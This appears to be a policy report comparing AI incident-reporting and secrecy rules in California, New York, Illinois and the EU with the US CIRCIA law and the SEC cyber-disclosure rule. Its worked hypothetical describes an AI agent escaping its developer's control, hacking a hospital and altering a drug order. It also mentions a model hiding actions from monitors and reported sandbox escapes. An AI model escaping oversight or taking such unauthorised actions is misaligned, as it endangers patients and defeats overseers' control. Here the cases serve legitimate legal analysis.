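The European duty is enforceable today, unlike those in New York and Illinois. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover, though The Next Web counted only 36 people in the unit responsible. The Code's deadlines bind only its signatories, so the AI Office would have to show that any other company's delay was "undue".

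### Article 78 and what Europeans can learn

Article 78 of the AI Act sets the secrecy rules and, unlike an American public-records exemption, binds the authorities. According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, the Commission and other authorities must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, to protect trade secrets, investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. They may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. A European incident report might therefore be deleted without ever becoming public.

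The duty does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. If Larkfield reported a flaw in a program that other developers also used, Article 78 would not prevent the AI Office from warning them. The article does not specify when to warn them or how much to reveal.

The Code does not provide for a yearly public summary of incidents. It requires companies to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, but it has no similar requirement for incident reports. People in the EU can request the Commission's documents under a 2001 regulation on public access. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. It is unclear how a court would combine that test with Article 78, but the test at least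 leaves room to argue for the release of a particular report, whereas the three states exempt all incident reports from disclosure.

The Commission has also been willing to confirm whether a report exists. Its spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on one incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). In another case, a spokesperson confirmed a filing but would not give its date, which matters when the legal test is undue delay (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). Reporters still learned that there was a report to ask about, which California's law gives them no regular way to discover.

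Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU once they have concluded an arrangement that guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality. The article seems to be meant for national regulators, and it is unclear whether an agency of a single American state could be a partner. California and Illinois list only domestic recipients, so their reports would presumably have to reach Brussels through the federal government. New York's recipients include "other governmental entities", which might allow it to share reports directly with the AI Office.

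### Washington

Congress had passed no comparable law when Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026, and he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to enact one. That month, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* found no rule in force that required developers to disclose such incidents to the public, the way California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches.

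A federal law on AI incident reports would have to settle how the Freedom of Information Act applies to them. Without a specific exemption, only the Act's general exemptions would protect a report from disclosure.

Such a law could also redirect reports that would otherwise go to the states, because New York and Illinois, like California, can accept strict enough federal reporting rules in place of their own. New York, unlike California, would still require a copy when the developer files the federal report. Illinois would accept the federal rules only if they also required independent audits, but a developer that met them could satisfy the whole Illinois act, including its publication duties.

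The table sets out the four regimes as they stood in early December 2026.

| | First recipient | Deadline | Other governments that may see it | What the public may see | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Cal OES | 15 days | Federal government and state bodies | Yearly summary from January 2027 | In force |
| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Any government body the office chooses | Yearly summary from January 2028; possibly more by regulation | From 1 January 2027 |
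| Illinois | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Federal government and state bodies | Redacted audits from 2028; yearly summary from January 2029 | From 1 January 2027 |
| European Union | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | EU authorities; other countries under a confidentiality arrangement | Warnings; documents on request, after a case-by-case test | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

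### One incident under several laws

Suppose that in March 2027 an agent built on a model Larkfield sells in America and Europe escapes the company's control. It breaks into a hospital's computers and changes a drug order, and a patient falls seriously ill. At noon on Monday 1 March, Larkfield works out what happened. It must report to New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday. If it has signed the Code, it must also report to the AI Office by Saturday, because the agent carried out a cyberattack. California's deadline is 16 March, and filing in one place does not satisfy the duty to file in another.

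By mid-March, five authorities, including two in Illinois, hold an account of the same event. A journalist who requests all five accounts can expect the four state bodies to refuse. The Commission has to examine whether disclosure would cause harm and whether the public interest outweighs that harm. If Cal OES has forwarded its copy to a federal agency, the journalist can also ask that agency, which needs a federal ground for refusing. Release by any one of these bodies would end the secrecy.

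The copies also differ in detail. Larkfield could satisfy California with a few lines, while its final report to Brussels would explain the cause. The Brussels report, which is the one subject to a case-by-case test, would therefore be the fullest, but it would also contain the most material that Article 78 protects.

Readers could compare the yearly summaries to learn details that one state removed. In January 2028, California and New York might each describe the incident but remove different details, so that one mentions a hospital and the other the month. New York and Illinois will also publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements with them, which gives readers a set of names to start from.

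### Are reports wasted in a state agency?

Arnold and Llerena think governments should share reports much more freely. They argue that once a company has produced the information, society has already borne most of the burden of reporting, but it misses most of the benefit if the report stays in a state agency with limited authority. They want reports to reach governors, legislatures, the federal government and close allies. They also want governments to be able to inform the public and companies with the same vulnerability where appropriate. Confidential material would have to stay confidential throughout.

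Their complaint about information "locked away in a state agency in Illinois" is largely right about the summaries on internal use. Suppose a Larkfield summary described an unreleased model that had begun to hide its actions from monitors, but not in a way that counted as a reportable incident. Federal specialists might be able to interpret the summary, but Illinois's need-to-know rule would make it hard to share with them, while New York's office could send it to them.

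The complaint applies less well to incident reports, because all three states are already allowed, though not required, to send those to the federal government. Cal OES or its counterparts could legally keep a report without forwarding it, which would waste the report as much as a ban on sharing would.

How much value is lost depends on who can act. After the hospital incident, a state emergency agency could start alerting other hospitals, and an attorney general could start examining whether Larkfield had broken the law, without Washington's help. But if the cause were a flaw in software that Larkfield's competitors also ran, only those competitors could repair their own copies, and none of the three laws expressly provides for sending them the report. It is fair to say that "most of the benefit" is lost when only competitors can make the repair, but an exaggeration when state officials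 can act.

Arnold and Llerena may also underrate the drawbacks of sharing. A report can leak from each new recipient, and someone may be able to request it under another records law. A developer that expects its report to be shared may write a shorter one.

They cite the reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion as evidence that outside scrutiny is valuable. Within days, academics and employees of rival companies were asking how strong the test environment had been and how long OpenAI took to notice the escape. The questioners relied on accounts that the two companies had published, so the episode is better evidence for publication than for sharing reports between agencies. A report with only California's four fields would not have answered their questions.

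European reports would be more useful to American officials because the reports must state the causes of incidents. Sharing them would require an arrangement under Article 78(5), and an American agency would have to show that it could keep the reports confidential under the Freedom of Information Act.

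## How the US cyber-incident law CIRCIA protects reports

Congress has already written a secrecy rule for cyberattack reports of the kind that a federal AI law would need. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law on 15 March 2022 and is codified at 6 U.S.C. §§ 681–681g. Organizations that suffer serious attacks will have to report them to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In return, the law gives them much more protection than SB 53 gives a frontier developer. The duty to report has not started because it depends on a rule that the White House was still reviewing in November 2026.

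### Who must report, and what

The duty falls on a "covered entity", which must belong to one of 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, such as health care or information technology, and meet a definition that the act leaves CISA to write. In April 2024, CISA proposed a definition that would cover every organization in those sectors that is too big to count as a small business, plus smaller ones that meet criteria for their sector (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). AI is not one of the 16 sectors, but a large AI developer would probably count as part of information technology.

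Section 681b of the U.S. Code gives a covered entity 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident, starting when it "reasonably believes" that one has occurred. CISA may not set a shorter deadline. A large loss of confidential data or an attack that halts operations would qualify, but near misses don't. An organization that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too small to report.

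These reports must contain far more than California's four fields. As far as the information is available, the victim must describe the affected systems, the dates, the effect on its operations, the weaknesses the attacker exploited and the defences that were in place. It must also describe the attacker's methods, pass on anything that might identify the attacker, send updates until it has resolved the incident, and preserve the relevant data.

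A victim that files a CIRCIA report describes its own defences to the government and may admit that they were poor. Most of the protections Congress offered in exchange are in Section 681e of the U.S. Code.

### What each protection is for

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example, whose computers Larkfield's agent broke into, is a covered entity and admits in its report that the agent got in through a server the hospital had not updated for a year.

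Section 681e(b)(2) exempts the hospital's report from the federal Freedom of Information Act and equivalent state, tribal and local laws, so a journalist, a competitor or another attacker cannot use those laws to force its release. The exemption still applies if CISA gives a copy to a state agency, whereas SB 53's exemption does not cover copies held by federal agencies. Neither exemption has an end date.

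The hospital may also worry that a report written for security specialists will reach officials who deal with it on other matters. Under section 681e(a)(1), federal bodies may use the information "solely" for cybersecurity, to identify threats and vulnerabilities, to respond to specific threats of death or serious harm, to deal with serious threats to minors, and to investigate or prosecute certain crimes, including any "offense arising out of a cyber incident" that someone has reported. A tax inspector could not use the hospital's report to check its accounts. But the permitted uses are fairly broad, and the limits apply only to federal bodies.

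Health regulators might want to penalize the hospital for the neglected server. Section 681e(a)(5) forbids federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency" to regulate the reporting organization, including through enforcement. A regulator that finds the old server through its own inspection may still act. The ban also does not apply to a government body that expressly accepts reports to CISA in place of reports to itself. Reports may inform new cybersecurity regulations, so the hospital's admission could lead to a rule about updating servers without leading to a fine for the hospital.

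The patient who fell ill might sue over the attack. Section 681e(c)(1) would not block that suit, because it only requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over the submission of the report. Section 681e(c)(3) is more useful to the hospital. It stops either side from using the report as evidence or obtaining it through discovery, the stage at which each party demands the other's documents. It also covers anything created "for the sole purpose of preparing, drafting, or submitting such report". The patient's lawyers can still demand the server's logs and maintenance records, which exist for other reasons, and they can still win. As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Proposes Sweeping Cyber Incident Reporting for U.S. Companies* notes, filing a report does not absolve an organization of liability for the incident.

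The hospital's lawyers probably helped work out what happened. A client can normally refuse to reveal its lawyers' advice in court, but may lose that privilege by sharing the advice with an outsider. Under section 681e(b)(3), filing a report with CISA waives neither this privilege nor trade-secret protection. Under section 681e(b)(4), if the hospital has another matter pending before a federal official, its report does not count as an improper private communication with that official.

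An organization that neither reports an incident nor answers CISA's questions can lose some of CIRCIA's protection. When CISA suspects an unreported incident, section 681d of the U.S. Code lets it ask the organization for information, and an answer gets the same protection as a report filed on time. If CISA doesn't get an adequate answer within 72 hours, its director may issue a subpoena, and can give the information it obtains to the Attorney General or a federal regulator for enforcement or prosecution. The act sets no fine for a missed report, but a court can punish an organization that defies a subpoena. An organization is therefore better off reporting the incident, or at least answering CISA's first request.

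Section 681c extends the protections of section 681e to incident reports that the act does not require but organizations submit voluntarily. A developer that voluntarily reports a lesser incident to Cal OES has no such assurance, because SB 53 exempts a developer's incident report only if it concerns a critical safety incident.

### What CISA must pass on

CIRCIA's secrecy rules come with duties to share reports within the federal government. Section 681a(a)(10) of the U.S. Code requires CISA to make the information in a report available to the federal agencies responsible for the relevant sector, and to other appropriate federal agencies, within 24 hours of receiving it. Once the rule takes effect, section 681g will also require any federal agency that receives a cyber-incident report to give it to CISA within 24 hours.

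CISA must also review each report immediately for signs of a continuing threat. If it finds one, section 681e(a)(2) requires it to "rapidly disseminate to appropriate stakeholders" anonymized indicators of compromise and defensive measures. Other hospitals could learn which traces to look for but not which hospital was attacked. For unrepaired vulnerabilities, the law leaves the timing to the director, who must develop principles on when and how to share the information, consistent with industry practice and international standards.

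CIRCIA requires CISA to publish a quarterly report of aggregated, anonymized observations, findings and recommendations. CISA must also brief congressional leaders every month on the number of incident reports, any trends, and the known uses of the reports. The information on uses would let Congress notice if CISA were collecting reports and doing nothing with them. Once a year, CISA must publish how often it asked organizations about unreported incidents and issued subpoenas.

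None of these duties leads to publication of an individual report, even years later. When CISA gives information from required reports to infrastructure operators or the public, section 681e(d) requires it to anonymize "the victim who reported the information". Anonymity should be easier to maintain under CIRCIA than in California, because CISA will combine reports from 16 sectors, while Cal OES may receive reports from only a handful of developers.

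### The unfinished rule

CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024, and the act gave it 18 months to issue a final one. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that the agency missed the October 2025 deadline, sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and was still waiting for approval on 10 November. According to Fein and colleagues, a White House review can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until 30 December. The law-firm post *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) noted that the government had not made the draft public, so it was unclear how much CISA had changed the rule since 2024.

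Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Others may report voluntarily, and the older Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program can shield what they submit from disclosure. CIRCIA's text delays the duties to report but sets no separate start date for the protection of voluntary reports, so that protection arguably applies already. No organization has yet had to decide how much to write in a mandatory CIRCIA report, so the effect of the act's protections on those reports is not yet known.

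### Objections at the 2026 town halls

CISA held online town halls on the rule from 15 to 18 June 2026. It had planned them for March and April but postponed them because the Department of Homeland Security's funding had lapsed, as *CISA Reschedules Virtual Town Halls on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains. About 250 people attended the first, according to Bloomberg Government's *Health, Auto Sectors Call for Limits on Cyber Reporting Rule* (2026). CyberScoop's *Industry's message on CIRCIA* reports that speakers from industry mostly wanted the rule to cover fewer organizations and CISA to ask fewer questions.

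Some participants warned that gathering so much sensitive material in one place would be dangerous. Under the proposed rule, reports would include technical details of affected systems, exploited vulnerabilities and attackers' techniques, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). Fein and colleagues wrote that speakers were particularly concerned about information on system architecture, security controls and unfixed flaws. CISA acknowledged the concern and invited suggestions for requesting less information. In response to complaints about the 72-hour deadline, it also noted that an organization with limited information can file a short first report and supplement it later.

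The records exemption doesn't help with this objection, because it doesn't stop a hacker from breaking into CISA. The relevant protection is section 681e(a)(4), which requires CISA to store reports at least to the federal security standard for "moderate impact" systems. That is the middle of three levels, which seems modest for a collection of the weak points of American infrastructure. Filing in stages helps a little, because the victim may have repaired the flaw before describing it in full. Only leaving out the most dangerous details would fully answer the objection, but other organizations may need those details to protect themselves.

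The other main complaint was about duplicate reports. Under section 681b(a)(5)(B), an organization need not report to CISA if the law already requires it to give another federal agency "substantially similar" information in a similar time and that agency has an agreement to share the reports with CISA. In the proposed rule, CISA did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. Participants asked it to accept reports made under health-privacy law, the Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rules and various state schemes. CISA promised to coordinate with other authorities but did not commit to reconsidering how it interprets "substantially similar". Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize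 incident reporting* (2026)).

State reports can't qualify for this exception however CISA reads it, because the statute mentions only reports to another federal agency. If thieves stole Larkfield's weights and then used them to injure someone, Larkfield might have to file with both CISA and California. The ban on use by regulators covers information obtained by reporting *directly* to CISA. A company that reported only to its own regulator, and relied on that regulator to forward the report, would avoid filing twice but would probably lose the ban's protection.

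### How much of this California adopted

SB 53 includes the records exemption but little else from CIRCIA's list of protections. The table compares how the two laws treat an ordinary incident report.

| | CIRCIA | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from the receiving government's records law | Yes, 681e(b)(2) | Yes, 22757.13(f) |
| Exempt from other governments' records laws | Yes, state, tribal and local | No |
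| Government may use it only for listed purposes | Yes, for federal bodies, 681e(a)(1) | No |
| Regulators may not use it against the reporter | Yes, with exceptions, 681e(a)(5) | No |
| No lawsuit over the filing, and no use as evidence | Yes, 681e(c) | No |
| Filing preserves legal privilege | Yes, 681e(b)(3) | No express clause |
| Minimum security for stored reports | Yes, 681e(a)(4) | Perhaps, if related to internal use |
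| Warnings to others at risk | Required | No procedure |
| Aggregate reports | Every quarter, to the public | Every year, to the Legislature and Governor |

California's records exemption therefore keeps a developer's report from the public, but it does not protect the developer from officials or opponents in court. Cal OES may send the report to the Attorney General, who could use it as evidence that the developer made false statements about catastrophic risk. An injured person could also ask a court to order its production. The exemption does not by itself prevent that, although other rules of evidence might. Developers therefore have good reason to include little detail in the "short and plain statement" they file.

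California also left out most of what CIRCIA requires the government to do with reports. This omission is harder to defend than the missing legal protections, because requiring the government to pass on anonymized warnings would have placed little burden on developers.

SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal reporting law in place of SB 53's own reporting rules, so CIRCIA's protections could in principle extend to AI developers. But CIRCIA is a poor candidate because it doesn't cover the same events as SB 53. Also, if California expressly allowed developers to meet their state duty by reporting to CISA, CIRCIA's ban on using those reports against them would no longer apply to California.

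### When the reporter is the source of the harm

CIRCIA defines a covered cyber incident as one "experienced by a covered entity", so the organization that reports is the victim of the attack. This description sometimes fits an AI developer. When the intruder copied Larkfield's weights, Larkfield was a victim in the same sense as a bank or a hospital. If Larkfield were a covered entity, it would probably have to report the theft to CISA within 72 hours as a substantial loss of confidentiality, although California would not require a report. Nearly everything in section 681e makes sense for such a report.

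In the hospital incident, the hospital, not Larkfield, experienced the attack and must report it. Its report must include any identifying information it has on "each actor reasonably believed to be responsible", which could include Larkfield. In a real example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face was the company that experienced the incident in CIRCIA's sense.

The protections also mainly cover the victim. CISA must remove the hospital's name from what it publishes, but section 681e(d) does not mention the name of whoever caused the attack. The ban on use by regulators protects the activities of the covered entity that was attacked. A regulator could apparently use the hospital's report as a lead to start examining Larkfield, as long as any federal use fell within the listed purposes. It couldn't use the report itself as evidence, because the bar on doing so applies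 in any proceeding, whoever the defendant is.

Larkfield might try to get the same protections by filing a report first. Section 681c allows "entities" to report cyber incidents voluntarily and does not say that they must have been the victim. If a court read this literally, a company whose agent had broken into a hospital could tell CISA about it and gain some protection against the use of its own report. Congress presumably did not have that case in mind in 2022. The protection would be limited, since regulators could still use whatever they learned from the hospital.

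CIRCIA can serve as a precedent for AI incidents even when the developer is at fault, because it protects careless victims of cyberattacks too. If a hospital neglects its server and a patient suffers as a result, regulators still may not use the hospital's report to punish it. Congress accepted this to get information quickly. The government needs quick information from AI developers too, perhaps more so, since the developer may be the only one that knows what its model did. The developer is also not always to blame, for instance when a customer has gone to great lengths to get around its safeguards.

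Some of CIRCIA's protections suit AI incident reports better than others. The exemption from public-records laws suits them well, because a description of an unrepaired weakness is equally useful to attackers no matter who wrote it. Preserving legal privilege also suits them well, because it leaves outsiders no worse off than if the developer had filed nothing.

The bar on using reports as evidence would be acceptable only together with CIRCIA's duty to preserve data. The ill patient can do without the hospital's report because the server logs still exist. In a case against Larkfield, the patient would need records of what the agent did and what Larkfield knew about it, all of which Larkfield holds. SB 53 does not require developers to keep such records after an incident. If California barred the use of reports in court without adding a duty to preserve data, a developer could file a candid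 report, delete its logs under an ordinary retention policy, and leave the patient without evidence.

Of CIRCIA's protections, the ban on use by regulators is the least suited to AI incidents. When a hospital reports a cyberattack, the authorities mainly pursue the attacker, so they lose little by taking no action against the hospital. In two of SB 53's four categories, loss of control and deception of the developer, the danger comes from the developer's own model, and the state reduces it mainly by making the developer change something. A complete ban could stop the state from acting on the best evidence it has. A narrower ban might rule out fines based on the report alone while allowing emergency measures and penalties for lying. That would keep part of the incentive to be frank, if legal protection does make reports franker. There will be no evidence of that from CIRCIA until companies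 start filing reports under it.

Anonymity also works differently for a source. Other hospitals don't need to know which hospital an agent broke into, as long as they know what to look for. But a company that runs its own agents on Larkfield's model won't know to check unless the warning names Larkfield.

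## How the SEC rule lets public disclosure be delayed

Publicly traded companies must publicly disclose some of the same cyberattacks that CIRCIA would let them report in confidence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted this requirement on 26 July 2023 to benefit investors. The rule allows a delay only if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would be dangerous, and each delay expires unless extended.

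### What a company must publish

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that the incident is material. Companies file this public form to announce important events between their regular reports. Under a Supreme Court test, an incident is material if it would quite likely matter to a reasonable shareholder who was deciding whether to invest.

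The four business days a company has to disclose a cybersecurity incident start when it determines that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. The company has to make that determination "without unreasonable delay", but the rule gives no number of days.

The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely material impact on the company. If the company doesn't know some of this in time, it must add it in an amended filing. The SEC first proposed requiring more, including whether the company had repaired the damage. Some commenters objected that this would help attackers choose targets, and the SEC (2023) narrowed the requirements in its final rule.

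An instruction to Item 1.05 lets a company leave out specific or technical information about its planned response, its security systems and networks, or potential vulnerabilities, if that detail would impede its response or repairs. If Larkfield were a listed company, it could use this instruction to avoid explaining how an intruder got in, but not to hide the theft of part of an unreleased model's weights.

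The SEC kept the rule even though Congress had by then passed CIRCIA. It reasoned that companies were still disclosing too little despite its earlier guidance, and that confidential reports to the government would not give investors the information they needed. A listed company may therefore write both a detailed confidential report for CISA and a short public statement for investors about the same attack.

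### Obtaining a delay

Under Item 1.05(c), a company may postpone its filing if the Attorney General determines that the disclosure "poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety" and notifies the SEC in writing. To request a delay, the company contacts the FBI, directly or through another agency such as CISA. The FBI checks the facts against its own records, consults other agencies and sends the request with an evaluation to the Justice Department, which decides whether to grant it.

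Requesting a delay does not change the filing deadline, according to SEC staff interpretations last updated in June 2024 (SEC, 2017). If the Attorney General refuses the request or has not answered by the fourth business day, the company must file.

The law firm Debevoise (2023) reported that the FBI asks for ten items of information in each delay request, including the date, time and time zone of the company's decision that the incident was material. The FBI warned that it would deny any request not made immediately after that decision, according to The Record's *FBI explains how companies can delay SEC cyber incident disclosures*. In its guidelines of 12 December 2023, the Department of Justice (2023) advised companies to make contact well before they finish deciding whether an incident is material. SEC staff have confirmed that consulting the Department does not in itself make an incident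 material.

Suppose Larkfield decides on Monday 8 March that the theft of its weights is material. It must file by Friday 12 March unless it gets a delay. The table shows the longest delay it could get at each stage.

| Stage | Maximum length | Required finding | Latest end for Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| First delay | 30 days | Substantial risk to national security or public safety | 11 April |
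| Additional delay | 30 days | The same risk continues | 11 May |
| Final additional delay | 60 days | Extraordinary circumstances, and a continuing risk to national security | 10 July |
| Further delay | Set by the SEC | The Attorney General indicates that it is necessary, and the SEC issues an order | No fixed date |

A danger to public safety alone can therefore justify a delay of at most 60 days. One sentence in the Department's guidelines also mentions public safety in connection with the final 60 days, but the SEC's rule doesn't, and the guidelines do not have the force of law. After 120 days, the Attorney General can no longer extend the delay alone.

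When a delay ends without renewal, or the Attorney General decides partway through that the danger has passed, the company has four business days to file. If Larkfield used every day of the first three stages, it would have to publish by Thursday 15 July, 134 days after it discovered the theft.

The Attorney General's finding allows a company to delay disclosure but doesn't require it to. When an agency rather than the company wants the delay, the guidelines require the company's agreement. The government therefore can't use Item 1.05(c) to stop a company from warning its customers.

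### When the Justice Department would agree to a delay

The Department asks whether disclosing the incident would be dangerous, not whether the incident itself is. An attack on a power company may threaten many lives, but disclosing it usually adds little to the danger. According to the guidelines, companies can typically describe an incident in terms general enough to be safe, and prompt disclosure often benefits public safety as well as investors.

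They expect a company to know of grounds for delay in only three kinds of case:

- The attackers probably used a technique with no well-known defence, such as a software flaw that has no patch, and disclosure could lead to more attacks.
- The attack mainly affected a system containing sensitive government information, and disclosure would expose the system or the information to further attack.
- The company is repairing critical infrastructure or a critical system, and attackers could undermine the repair if they learned that the company had noticed them.

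The government may know of other dangers from disclosure, which might reveal a confidential source or warn criminals before a planned arrest or seizure of their equipment. An agency might also be repairing a critical system itself. In these cases the agency, rather than the company, would normally recommend the delay.

The Department can delay disclosure of some of the information without delaying all of it. For example, it might let a company publish the date of an attack but withhold its nature and scope. Together with the instruction on technical details, this lets a company withhold a dangerous detail without keeping the whole incident secret.

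The SEC rule lets a company delay disclosure that would endanger national security or the public. Embarrassment, a falling share price and the value of a trade secret aren't grounds for delay. An unfinished criminal investigation isn't enough by itself, though most state data-breach laws allow delay for that reason more readily.

Critics thought the delay clause was too narrow from the start. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, voted against the rule and argued in *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers* (2023) that it ignored the limits of the SEC's authority and the interests of investors. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* predicted that the Attorney General would grant delays only in exceptional cases, so companies would still have to announce attacks they had not yet contained.

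### The delays at AT&T and F5

AT&T and F5, which makes equipment and software for managing network traffic, both stated in their filings that the Justice Department had approved a delay. The table counts days from when each company learned of its incident.

| | AT&T | F5 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned of the incident | 19 April 2024 | 9 August 2025 |
| First finding by the Department | 9 May 2024 (day 20) | 12 September 2025 (day 34) |
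| Second finding | 5 June 2024 (day 47) | None mentioned |
| Public filing | 12 July 2024 (day 84) | 15 October 2025 (day 67) |

AT&T's filing described a theft from a workspace on another company's cloud platform. Between 14 and 25 April, intruders copied call and text records for nearly all of AT&T's wireless customers. The records, mostly from May to October 2022, showed who had contacted whom but not what they said. AT&T worked with law enforcement during the delay, and by the time it filed, it understood that the authorities had caught at least one person.

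AT&T appears to have used almost all the time available. If its filing was originally due on 9 May, two delays of 30 days would have ended on Monday 8 July. AT&T filed four business days later, on 12 July.

F5 blamed the theft on a government-backed intruder who had kept access to its systems for a long time. The intruder took some of the source code for BIG-IP, F5's main product line, and information about BIG-IP flaws that the company was still fixing. F5 published security updates on the day it disclosed the theft, and CISA ordered federal agencies to install them. F5 said it knew of no attacks that used the undisclosed flaws.

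F5's delay seems to fit the Department's guidelines well. If the company had announced the theft in September without the updates, customers would have known they were at risk but could have done less about it. But the intruder already had the information about the flaws, and customers who knew that could have watched their networks more closely or disconnected some equipment. The delay kept news of the theft from customers as well as from other attackers.

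AT&T's delay is harder to judge. Thieves had already copied the call records, so customers could not have protected them by installing an update. The delay may have helped investigators find the thieves or protected people whose contacts were sensitive, such as officials. Neither company's filing gives the Department's reasons, so outsiders can't check whether the Department applied its own guidelines.

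The Attorney General's delays account for only part of the time before disclosure. The Attorney General's finding has to reach the SEC before the filing is due, so F5 cannot have judged its incident material before 8 September. At least 30 of the 67 days had therefore passed before the four-day deadline started to run. For AT&T, it was at least 14 days. F5 may well have needed that long to investigate, but a strict limit on delays does little to speed up publication if a company can take a month to decide that the duty to disclose applies.

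F5's investors had more at stake than AT&T's. F5's shares fell by more than 10% on the day after its filing, so people who had bought them in September had paid a price that did not reflect the theft. AT&T told investors that it did not expect a material effect on its finances. Each approved delay also gives people who know about an incident more time to trade on it before the public finds out. One supporter of the rule had told the SEC that faster disclosure would reduce insider trading because fewer people would have time to do this.

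AT&T and F5 may not be the only companies that have used the clause. The clause doesn't require a company to say, when it eventually files, that the government agreed to a delay, and neither the clause nor the Department's guidelines provide for a published count of requests, approvals or refusals.

### The banks' petition to rescind the rule

On 22 May 2025, five financial trade groups asked the SEC to abolish Item 1.05. They included the American Bankers Association and SIFMA, which represents securities firms. SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance* (2025) gives six reasons:

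- Public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting, which lets the authorities warn other potential victims.
- The delay process is narrow and complicated, and gets in the way of both repairs and police work.
- Companies can't tell which incidents they must disclose.
- Ransomware gangs use the rule to put pressure on their victims.
- Early disclosure creates insurance and liability problems.
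- Companies discuss incidents less openly, internally and with each other, when they may have to justify a public filing.

The groups renewed their case on the first point in a letter of 10 April 2026, SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K*. They counted at least ten separate confidential federal reporting requirements for financial institutions. They also argued that an early public filing gives companies and CISA less time to circulate indicators of compromise before the attackers know they have been detected. This objection is strongest when the intruder is still inside the company's systems, and the Department's third ground for delay covers that situation only for critical infrastructure and critical systems.

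The letter also criticizes the delay process for burdening a company while it is still working out what happened. The company has to explain the incident to the FBI, and several agencies have to reach a decision within four business days. Small companies may not have the staff for this. A government shutdown could also leave nobody to answer a request, and because the company must publish if the Attorney General does not respond, information that is dangerous to disclose could become public.

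The groups write that the process has not reliably prevented harmful disclosures, and cite their experience over the previous 18 months. But in discussing the delay, they give no example of a request the Department wrongly refused, or of an attack that followed. Companies can get a delay in time, as AT&T and F5 did, though both are large.

The evidence about extortion is more concrete. The petition cites a gang called AlphV, which attacked the software company MeridianLink and complained to the SEC in November 2023 that the company had not disclosed the breach. But companies did not have to comply with Item 1.05 until 18 December 2023, so the gang was threatening MeridianLink with a duty that did not yet apply. Gangs also threaten to publish stolen data, and could still do so if the SEC repealed the rule.

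The groups also cite companies' filings as evidence that the older rules are enough. Item 8.01 of the same form lets companies announce events voluntarily. In May 2024, an SEC official asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had judged material. Since then, according to the letter, companies have made about 50 cyber filings under Item 8.01, while filings under Item 1.05 more than halved in 2025. But companies may have moved their less serious incidents to Item 8.01 because the official asked them to. The numbers also do not show how many companies would have announced a serious incident promptly if they had been free to wait.

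Without Item 1.05, companies would still have to cover material cyber risks and incidents in their regular reports, and could not mislead investors. The groups argue that investors would then get fewer but more accurate announcements. They may be right about accuracy, since a company knows more after a month than after a week. But the SEC had already tried relying on general rules and guidance, and found in 2023 that companies were still disclosing too little. Its Investor Advisory Committee had supported the proposed incident-disclosure requirement.

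The SEC has no deadline for answering a petition. On 13 January 2026, its chair opened a review of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure rules, and invited comments (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). The April letter was sent in response. The rule was still in place on 12 June, when *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reported that the same groups were asking Congress to keep a law on confidential threat-sharing. In November, the SEC proposed an overhaul of its disclosure rules on executive pay (WilmerHale, 2026, *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements*).

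### Which AI incidents the rule would cover

The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence "on or conducted through" a company's information systems that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. The theft of Larkfield's weights clearly meets this definition. If Larkfield were listed and the theft were material, the company would have to disclose the theft publicly, even though SB 53 would not require it to tell Cal OES.

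The rule applies less clearly to the hospital incident, because Larkfield's agent may have acted through Larkfield's computers but endangered the hospital's systems. As under CIRCIA, the duty to disclose would most naturally fall on the victim, here the hospital's owner, if it was a listed company. Larkfield might have to tell investors about lawsuits or lost customers in its regular reports, but it would have no four-day deadline.

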